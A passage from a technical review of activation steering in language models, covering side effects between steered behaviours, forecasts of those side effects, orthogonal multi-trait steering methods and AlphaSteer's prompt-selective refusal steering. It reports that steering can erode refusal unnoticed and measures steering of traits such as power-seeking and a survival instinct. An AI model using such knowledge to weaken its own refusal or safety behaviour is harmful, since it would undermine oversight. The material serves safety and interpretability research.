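Subspace overlap correlated with the size of the side effects at about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Strong effects occurred mainly when the overlap was high and the removed subspace was also close to the directions that best tracked the model's decision to refuse. This fits the account based on readout directions. However, the researchers excluded those directions when they computed the overlap, then intervened on subspaces that still contained them. This mismatch may partly explain why overlap was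 a weak predictor.

### How much a cosine predicts

The cosine between two steering vectors gives some information about side effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered one behaviour at a time, using vectors about 20% as long as a typical activation, and measured the other six with two-choice questions. Testing all 42 ordered pairs at seven depths in each model gave 1,176 measurements.

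Raj computed the rank correlation between the cosines and the side effects for each model and depth, and the average was 0.29. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven behaviours' labels, and only the original one gave a correlation this strong, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Ong and colleagues' results are in a similar range. Their figures of 6%, 1% and 19% of variance explained correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.25, 0.1 and 0.44.

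The sign of the cosine also indicated the direction of the side effect in a smaller experiment on personality traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that adding a vector for nervousness also made a model more careless, as the positive correlation between the traits would suggest. This side effect was 18% as large as the intended effect, although the paper describes its trait vectors as approximately orthogonal.

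When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the side effect was only 0.04. Discarding the signs makes any weak correlation much weaker. If both quantities were normally distributed around zero, a signed correlation of 0.29 would leave a correlation below 0.1 between their sizes. The low figure therefore doesn't show that cosines predict the sign of a side effect but not its size. They are a weak guide to side effects in general, and Raj found almost no evidence that side effects are smaller when the angle is closer to a right angle.

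The best similarity measure also differs between models. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, whitening raised the explained variance from 6% to 22% in Gemma-3-4B and from 1% to 23% in Gemma-3-12B, but lowered it in Qwen. Removing the component that the vectors had most in common also helped in Gemma-3-12B, but in Qwen it eliminated most of the variance the cosine had explained. Finding the best measure for a new model would require the cross-effect matrix that the measure is supposed to predict. In a smaller experiment that steered each behaviour at its own layer, the cosine explained none of the variance.

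A common safety check compares a new steering vector with the refusal vector. In the three models, the cosine between the two vectors correlated with the measured change in refusal at −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. These estimates are uncertain, but they rule out the moderate positive correlation that would make the check useful. A low cosine with the refusal vector is therefore not evidence that steering leaves refusal intact. *STR* (2026), which trains an intervention to preserve other specified behaviours, cites the study as a reason to measure the intended effect and the side effects separately.

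Angles between vectors can't help predict side effects on an ability for which nobody has computed a vector. Raj also chose steering strengths intended to keep losses on three general benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell by about 10 points on average, though the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings.

The direction of a learned vector still matters a great deal. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, Raj's vectors changed the behaviour they targeted by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for random vectors of the same length. Vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels on the example pairs did little better than random ones.

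The comparison with random vectors also helps explain why steering one behaviour can affect another even when their steering vectors are nearly orthogonal. A learned vector's cosine with another behaviour's steering vector may be as small as a random vector's, but its inner product with that behaviour's readout direction can be much larger.

Geometry may be more useful for estimating a vector's total side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. Predictions based only on geometric measures, such as how closely a feature's direction aligned with its neighbours, had rank correlations with this count of 0.51 in GPT-2 Small, 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.09 in Pythia-70M. These measures included vector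 length, which Duan did not equalise, so the correlations may partly reflect longer vectors having larger effects. Ong and colleagues found something similar for whole behaviours, where a summary of the cosines ranked vectors by their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

To forecast individual side effects, Ong and colleagues estimated how the later layers transform a steering vector. Their method uses only answers from the unsteered model:

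1. Record the activations for 1,288 to 2,039 answers at the steered layer and at a second layer four or five layers later.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour B, fit a linear probe r_B that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
4. Multiply A's steering vector by W and take the inner product with B's probe.

The forecast is

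(Wv_A) · r_B = v_A · (Wᵀr_B)

On the right-hand side, Wᵀr_B replaces B's readout direction. The method uses one vector to steer a behaviour and another to measure it, so the forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A. The method also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector. The forecast needs far less data than measuring the cross-effect matrix, which took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

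The researchers tested the forecast on one steered behaviour at a time, without using that behaviour's measured side effects. They included only the 37 to 46 affected behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table gives the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
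| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector, W and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured change in activations and probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Side effects of the most similar steering vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast is more accurate than the cosine in every model, though it remains far below the limit set by measurement noise. Copying the side effects of the most similar vector, as measured by cosine, works better still. Cosines suit this task because if v_A and v_C point in nearly the same direction, then g_B · v_A and g_B · v_C are nearly equal for every behaviour B, so steering A and steering C should have similar side effects. But copying requires side-effect measurements for many other vectors in the same model.

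Ong and colleagues also tested whether the forecast correctly predicted amplification or suppression. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it gave the right sign for 68%, 78% and 71% in the three models, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The ordinary cosine was right for 66%, 75% and 67%, according to an appendix. In a matched comparison, the forecast's advantage over the cosine was 1 to 4 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero in each model. The cosine therefore accounts for most of the forecast's ability to predict the sign, at least for behaviours with a steering vector.

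The forecast predicted the correct sign for at least 90% of the largest side effects it identified. But it identified only about a fifth of the largest effects at this threshold, so a short list of predicted side effects would miss most of the serious ones.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which is steered. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. A list of the behaviours that other vectors had changed most identified large side effects better than the forecast did. An engineer who can run only a few tests might therefore start with those behaviours, whatever their angles to the new vector.

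The probes seem to be the main source of error. Using the actual change in activations instead of Wv_A clearly helped only in Gemma-3-12B. Fitting the readouts to the measured side effects of other vectors instead raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. A linear readout can therefore predict side effects fairly well, but a probe trained to recognise a behaviour in ordinary text often points in the wrong direction.

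Other experiments show that the best direction for detecting a behaviour can be far from the best direction for controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the two directions in Gemma 2-2B-it were almost identical for output format but about 83° apart for hallucination. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best probe direction differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering directions tended to be closer to the difference in means.

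### When removing the overlap changes little

If small overlaps between steering vectors caused the side effects, projecting out those overlaps should remove the side effects. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in a model where they had deliberately linked the behaviours. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with documents about fictitious characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, Quanquer studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

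After this training, the model still did not express the second behaviour of any pair in ordinary answers. Hahm and colleagues then computed a steering vector for each pair's first behaviour by comparing answers with and without it. Adding the owl vector made the model name the acacia as its favourite tree, and adding the quantum vector made it say it wanted to conquer humanity. The table gives the highest rate of the second behaviour across the layers and strengths they tried.

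| Character | First behaviour steered | Second behaviour, original vector | Second behaviour, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Explaining like a rubber duck | 70% | 60% |

For the last column, the researchers projected the second behaviour's steering vector out of the first one's, making the two exactly perpendicular. The differences between the last two columns mean little, because each behaviour had only ten test questions and the model gave one deterministic answer to each. The rates also come from the best of many settings, and the second behaviour appeared only in limited ranges of layer and strength. But it never appeared when they steered the model without the document training, so selecting the best setting cannot explain the effect.

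The projection removes only one vector for the second behaviour, but a behaviour can have many, as the 800 coding vectors showed. It can also leave a component along the second behaviour's readout direction. In the thoroughness and uncertainty example, v_A and v_B are already perpendicular, so projecting one out of the other changes nothing. Projecting out g_B instead turns v_A into (0.8, −0.4), which still raises thoroughness by 1 and no longer changes uncertainty disclosure. The effect on thoroughness stays the same because the two readout directions are perpendicular in this example. In a real model, one would also have to estimate g_B.

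Hahm and colleagues' results suggest that training can create a side effect without putting the two steering vectors close together. For instance, training on the documents may have led the later layers to associate an interest in quantum mechanics with Quanquer, and then to produce the character's other traits. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

Separate directions can also work much as hoped. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared how four language models describe their attitude to risk with the risks they take. They measured self-description with two personality questionnaires, and behaviour with a card game and a balloon game in which the model chooses how far to pursue a reward before it risks a loss. They built steering vectors in nine ways and counted an effect only if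 it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

Vectors from personality descriptions, such as that of a thrill-seeker, changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and its choices in none. Vectors from the model's own risky and cautious choices changed its choices in all 16 tests but only weakly affected its questionnaire answers. Vectors from direct instructions to take or avoid risks often changed both. However, only 32% of their effect on choices remained after the researchers removed directions for surface cues, such as naming large quantities.

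The vectors that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-descriptions. Each set of vectors kept 92% to 102% of its effect after the directions for the other kind of output were removed from it. Combining a vector for riskier choices with one for more cautious self-descriptions, or the reverse, moved the models' choices and self-descriptions in opposite directions in 77% of cases.

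Even so, separate vectors can depend on the same later processing. The vectors from instructions and those from the model's own choices both changed behaviour, and each type kept about 92% of its effect when the researchers removed the other type's directions from it. When they instead removed those directions from the activations at every layer and token, the instruction vectors kept only 61% of their effect and the choice vectors 40%. Tests of representational independence are designed to detect this kind of failure. The result does not show that choices and self-descriptions share this processing, because it concerns two ways of changing the same output. Removing directions from every activation may also disrupt the model's ability to answer at all.

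Some vectors for risky choices also made the model describe itself as slightly more willing to take risks. The larger this side effect was, the harder it was to move words and actions in opposite directions with a combined vector. Removing the geometric overlap between the two vectors before combining them left the success rate largely unchanged.

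## Steering several traits at once with orthogonal vectors

A developer may want an assistant that is warm towards users without being sycophantic, which means raising one trait and lowering another in the same answer. The steering vectors for such traits often overlap. Several methods make the traits orthogonal, regardless of how the model represents them. Because the methods impose this orthogonality, researchers need to test whether the traits also separate in the model's output, not only in the method's coordinates.

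### What goes wrong with addition

Take two steering vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.6:

u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

The sum u₁ + u₂ = (1.6, 0.8) has an inner product of 1.6 with each vector. If the later layers read each trait along its steering vector, each trait receives a push 60% larger than intended. If we add u₁ and subtract u₂ instead, the inner products are 0.4 and −0.4, so each trait receives only 40% of the intended push.

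Real vectors also differ in length. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B. The longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and the trait with the longest vector changed with depth. In a simple sum, the longest vector dominates. Scaling all vectors to the same length fixes this, but their directions still overlap. For conversational tones in the same model, the cosine was 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors and −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors.

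The simplest remedy is to project the first vector out of the second. In the example, u₂ − 0.6u₁ = (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8. Adding this to u₁ gives (1, 0.8), whose inner products with the original vectors are 1 and 1.24. The first trait receives the intended amount, but the second still receives too much, because u₁ has a component of 0.6 along u₂. If we instead project u₂ out of u₁, the remainder is (0.64, −0.48), also of length 0.8, and adding it to u₂ swaps the two inner products. The result depends on which trait goes first, and there is no geometric reason to prefer either order.

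Projection works better when the vectors overlap with a known, unwanted direction. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for ten concepts, drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The ordinary vectors reached a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and their steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.58. The researchers' own method reached 0.54 without topic labels, by keeping only directions in which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts.

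This improvement shows up in the model's output, but the overlap came from an unbalanced choice of examples. Warmth and sycophancy may instead overlap because the traits are related. In the earlier experiments with deliberately linked behaviours, removing the overlap between two steering vectors left the side effects largely in place.

### One coordinate for each trait

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, developed a method that does not depend on the order. It begins by replacing "push" with "set". Instead of adding the same vector to every activation x, it moves each activation to a chosen position t along the steering direction u:

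x′ = x + (t − u · x)u

At strength +1, t is the average position of the examples that show the trait, and at −1 it is the average position of those that do not. In practice, the researchers first adjust these end points to the range where the trait responds to steering. For power-seeking, the response flattened below about −0.6 times the original vector and peaked at about 0.5 times that vector.

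If we set traits one after another, the result still depends on the order. Suppose an activation starts at (0, 0) in the plane of u₁ and u₂, and we want a position of 1 along both. Setting the first trait moves the activation to (1, 0). Setting the second then moves it to (1.24, 0.32), so its position along u₁ is now 1.24 instead of 1.

To prevent this, the method gives each trait its own coordinate by writing the activation as

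x = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

where r is perpendicular to both steering vectors. It sets z₁ and z₂ to the desired values and leaves r alone. If the activation's part in the plane is (p, q), then z₁ = p − 0.75q and z₂ = 1.25q. In these coordinates u₁ becomes (1, 0) and u₂ becomes (0, 1), so they are orthogonal. As noted earlier, some inner product makes any set of linearly independent vectors orthogonal.

Ogasawara and colleagues prove that, for linearly independent steering vectors, this method can reach any combination of coordinates exactly. Changing one coordinate leaves the others unchanged, and the order of the changes doesn't matter. These guarantees apply only at the edited layer.

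They also separate the traits less than they seem to. By the formula, raising z₁ by 1 adds u₁ to the activation, just as ordinary steering does. Raising both coordinates by 1 adds (1.6, 0.8), the same sum as before. If the later layers read the traits as z₁ and z₂, the traits do not interfere under this method or under plain addition. If the later layers read along u₁ and u₂, both traits still receive too much. The method differs from addition only in that it sets each coordinate to a fixed value, wherever the activation started.

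The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and two-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. The score was the difference in logits between the two answers. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the steering strength for the other trait varies, so lower is better. Range is how far steering can move a trait's score while the steering strength for the other trait stays fixed, so higher is better. The table gives averages over pairs of traits whose vectors had cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87.

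| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting traits in turn | 0.98 if measured trait goes first, 0.36 if second | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting trait coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Compared with plain addition, setting the coordinates reduced sensitivity by 45% and roughly doubled the range. Most of the improvement seems to come from setting the coordinates rather than separating them. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness had a cosine of only 0.03, so there was almost no overlap to remove, yet sensitivity still fell from 0.57 to 0.22 for one trait and from 0.32 to 0.10 for the other. Setting overlapping traits in turn gives an average sensitivity of 0.67 over the two positions, lower than 0.83, but using the coordinates has the advantage of treating both traits alike.

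A test that steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers supports the same conclusion. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Plain addition | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Setting traits in turn | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Setting trait coordinates | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

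Setting the coordinates had a less consistent advantage over addition elsewhere. In Qwen 3 8B, it gave a larger average range than addition when the other trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54), but a smaller one when the other trait was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62). When another model rated written answers from 0 to 10, setting the coordinates increased the range by only 15% to 18% over addition. Setting traits in turn, which had done well on the two-choice questions, produced a range below 0.2 points. The researchers ran the sensitivity test only on two-choice questions, so the evidence for reduced interference is limited to that format.

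The results for warmth and sycophancy show most clearly what the coordinates fail to separate. The scores are again percentages of two-choice questions.

| Intervention | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Lower sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Raise warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by addition in trait coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting trait coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

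In the last row, the method sets the warmth coordinate to its full positive value, yet warmth is still 18.5 points lower than without steering. The traits still interfere with each other in the output even though their coordinates are separate. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute this interference to entanglement that their linear method cannot remove. They tried to give the warm and cold example answers the same substance, but the warm ones were usually longer.

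The paper credits orthogonalisation for the 12-point gain from adding in trait coordinates. But by the paper's own formula, this method adds the same vectors as plain addition, so the two methods should score the same at equal strengths. The gain must have another cause, perhaps a difference in strength.

### Rotating inside a joint subspace

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, replaces the separate edits with one rotation:

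1. For each trait, take the difference-in-means direction and the main direction in which the individual differences vary around it.
2. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span all these directions. The resulting joint subspace has at most two dimensions per trait.
3. For each token, take the inner product of the activation with each trait's difference-in-means direction. A negative value means that the trait needs correcting.
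4. Add up the directions of the traits that need correcting, each weighted by the size of its negative value, and scale the result to length one. This is the target direction t. If no trait needs correcting, leave the activation unchanged.
5. Turn the part of the activation inside the joint subspace until it points along t.

The new activation is

h′ = ‖h_in‖ t + h_⊥

where h_in is the part inside the subspace and h_⊥ is the perpendicular remainder. ORBIT applies this in every layer, to the normalised activations that the attention and feed-forward blocks receive.

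Leaving h_⊥ unchanged preserves information outside the subspace at that point, but correcting one trait can still weaken another. Suppose two traits have the directions (1, 0) and (−0.45, 0.89), which are about as opposed as concise and expert, and h_in is (−3, 4). The inner products are −3 and 4.9, so only the first trait needs correcting. The rotation turns h_in into (5, 0), which raises the first trait's value to 5 but lowers the second's to −2.25. The next intervention would then correct the second trait, which could lower the first trait's value.

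Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of five tones and of five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). A judge model rated each target from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings when they steered three targets at once.

| Model | Tones, unsteered | Tones, addition | Tones, ORBIT | Traits, unsteered | Traits, addition | Traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
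| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT steered traits much better than addition did and tones about equally well, with similar coherence. The average score can rise even when one target gets worse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the least improved of three tones fell by 0.99 points on average under both methods. The least improved of three traits rose by 0.24 under ORBIT and fell by 0.14 under addition.

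The researchers also tried rotating for one trait at a time and projecting each update out of the previous trait's plane. For empathy and sycophancy, this raised sycophancy to only 2.00 in either order, from 1.94 without steering. ORBIT raised sycophancy to 3.44 and empathy from 6.75 to 8.75. For concise and expert, ORBIT averaged 7.03, only slightly above the 6.91 from averaging two separate rotations.

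ORBIT's success may be due more to addition than to rotation. An optional final step, the "boost", adds trait vectors to tokens that need correcting. Across all pairs of traits in Qwen, the average rating was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the standard boost, so addition produced nearly four fifths of the gain. ORBIT's selectivity and its use of every layer may also matter more than the rotation.

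These ratings cover only the traits the researchers were trying to change. They show that several traits can rise together, but not whether one can change while the others stay the same. In another test, ORBIT made answers more casual (1.50 to 8.19) and less expert (7.31 to 1.41). This combination was probably easy, since casual answers rarely sound academic.

### When rotation and addition differ

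Rotation alone is weak in ORBIT because it can only redirect the part of an activation that is already in the subspace. If an activation has length 10 and its part inside the subspace has length 1, rotating that part fully onto the target gives the activation a cosine of only 0.1 with the target. Other methods rotate the whole activation towards a steering direction, which allows any cosine but shrinks the activation's other components.

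Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared whole-activation rotation with addition at the same final angle. Suppose an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to the steering direction, and we want the cosine between them to be 0.7. Rotation gives the activation a component of 7 along the steering direction and shrinks the perpendicular component from 10 to 7.1. Addition leaves the perpendicular component at 10 and adds 9.8 along the steering direction, so the length grows to 14. The two resulting activations point the same way and differ only in length. For a cosine of 0.1, addition would increase the length by only 0.5%, so the choice matters only for strong steering.

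The researchers tested seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes detected these concepts about equally well after every activation was scaled to length one, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. The concepts are therefore encoded mainly in the activations' direction. Length still affected fluency. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

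Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. But lengthening an activation does not change the steered concept's share of it. If the model normalises the input to each block, the next block receives the same input whatever the activation's length. Length matters when that block adds its output, which changes a longer activation proportionally less. Perhaps later layers produce poor outputs from strongly rotated activations, and the extra length reduces the effect of those outputs.

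How the steering is distributed across tokens also matters. Restoring the original length after ordinary addition made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle produced much higher perplexity at high strengths, although both methods preserved length and had the same average cosine. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets a lower target alignment for tokens that start less aligned with the steering direction, because a fixed target angle forces large rotations on tokens nearly perpendicular to it. Aparin and Gaintseva steered one concept at a time, so their results concern fluency, not whether rotation separates traits.

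### An edit that nearly vanishes on ordinary prompts

Another use of orthogonality is to confine steering to the prompts that need it. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, learn a matrix Δ that computes a different steering vector for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength. Δh should be close to a refusal vector r for harmful prompts and close to zero for ordinary ones. To keep it near zero for ordinary prompts, the researchers let Δ respond only to the approximate null space of the ordinary activations, meaning the directions in which those activations have almost no component.

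Suppose ordinary prompts give activations such as (5, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), and harmful ones give (4, 2). A matrix whose output is r times half the second coordinate adds all of r to the harmful activations and at most 5% of it to the ordinary ones. But it would also add half of r to the activation (4, 1) from an unfamiliar, harmless prompt.

The researchers used about 14,000 ordinary prompts. Activations this numerous and varied would normally span all of a model's few thousand dimensions, leaving no exact null space, so the researchers treat the weakest directions, typically the weakest 60%, as empty. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts (harmful requests disguised to avoid refusal) that each model refused, and its average score on four benchmarks of ordinary usefulness.

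| Model | Refused, unsteered | Refused, fixed refusal vector | Refused, AlphaSteer | Usefulness, unsteered | Usefulness, fixed refusal vector | Usefulness, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

This clearly separates kinds of prompt in the output, but it does not separate traits. The constraint does not make r perpendicular to the vectors for other behaviours. When AlphaSteer adds r to a harmful prompt, or to an ordinary prompt that resembles one, r can have the same side effects as before.

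How well the method protects a new kind of prompt depends on the training prompts, because

‖Δh‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖Ph‖

where P projects onto the supposedly empty directions and ‖Δ‖ is the most by which Δ can stretch a vector. Sheng and colleagues tested this by removing all the mathematics prompts from the training data. The coverage of mathematics activations, roughly the share of their squared length in directions that the training prompts cover, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84% in Llama and fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 78% in Gemma. With only 100 questions, these falls could be noise.

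A coverage of 0.92 was enough for mathematics, but it is not a general threshold. Δ responds most strongly to the directions that distinguish harmful prompts, so the uncovered 8% of an activation's squared length would have far more effect if it lay in those directions. For a harmless question about poisons or computer security, much of it might. One of the four benchmarks consists of safe questions that sound dangerous, and Llama answered 91.2% of them with AlphaSteer, compared with 92.4% without steering and 4.0% with the fixed refusal vector. For other sensitive subjects, measuring refusals directly would be more reliable than using a coverage score.
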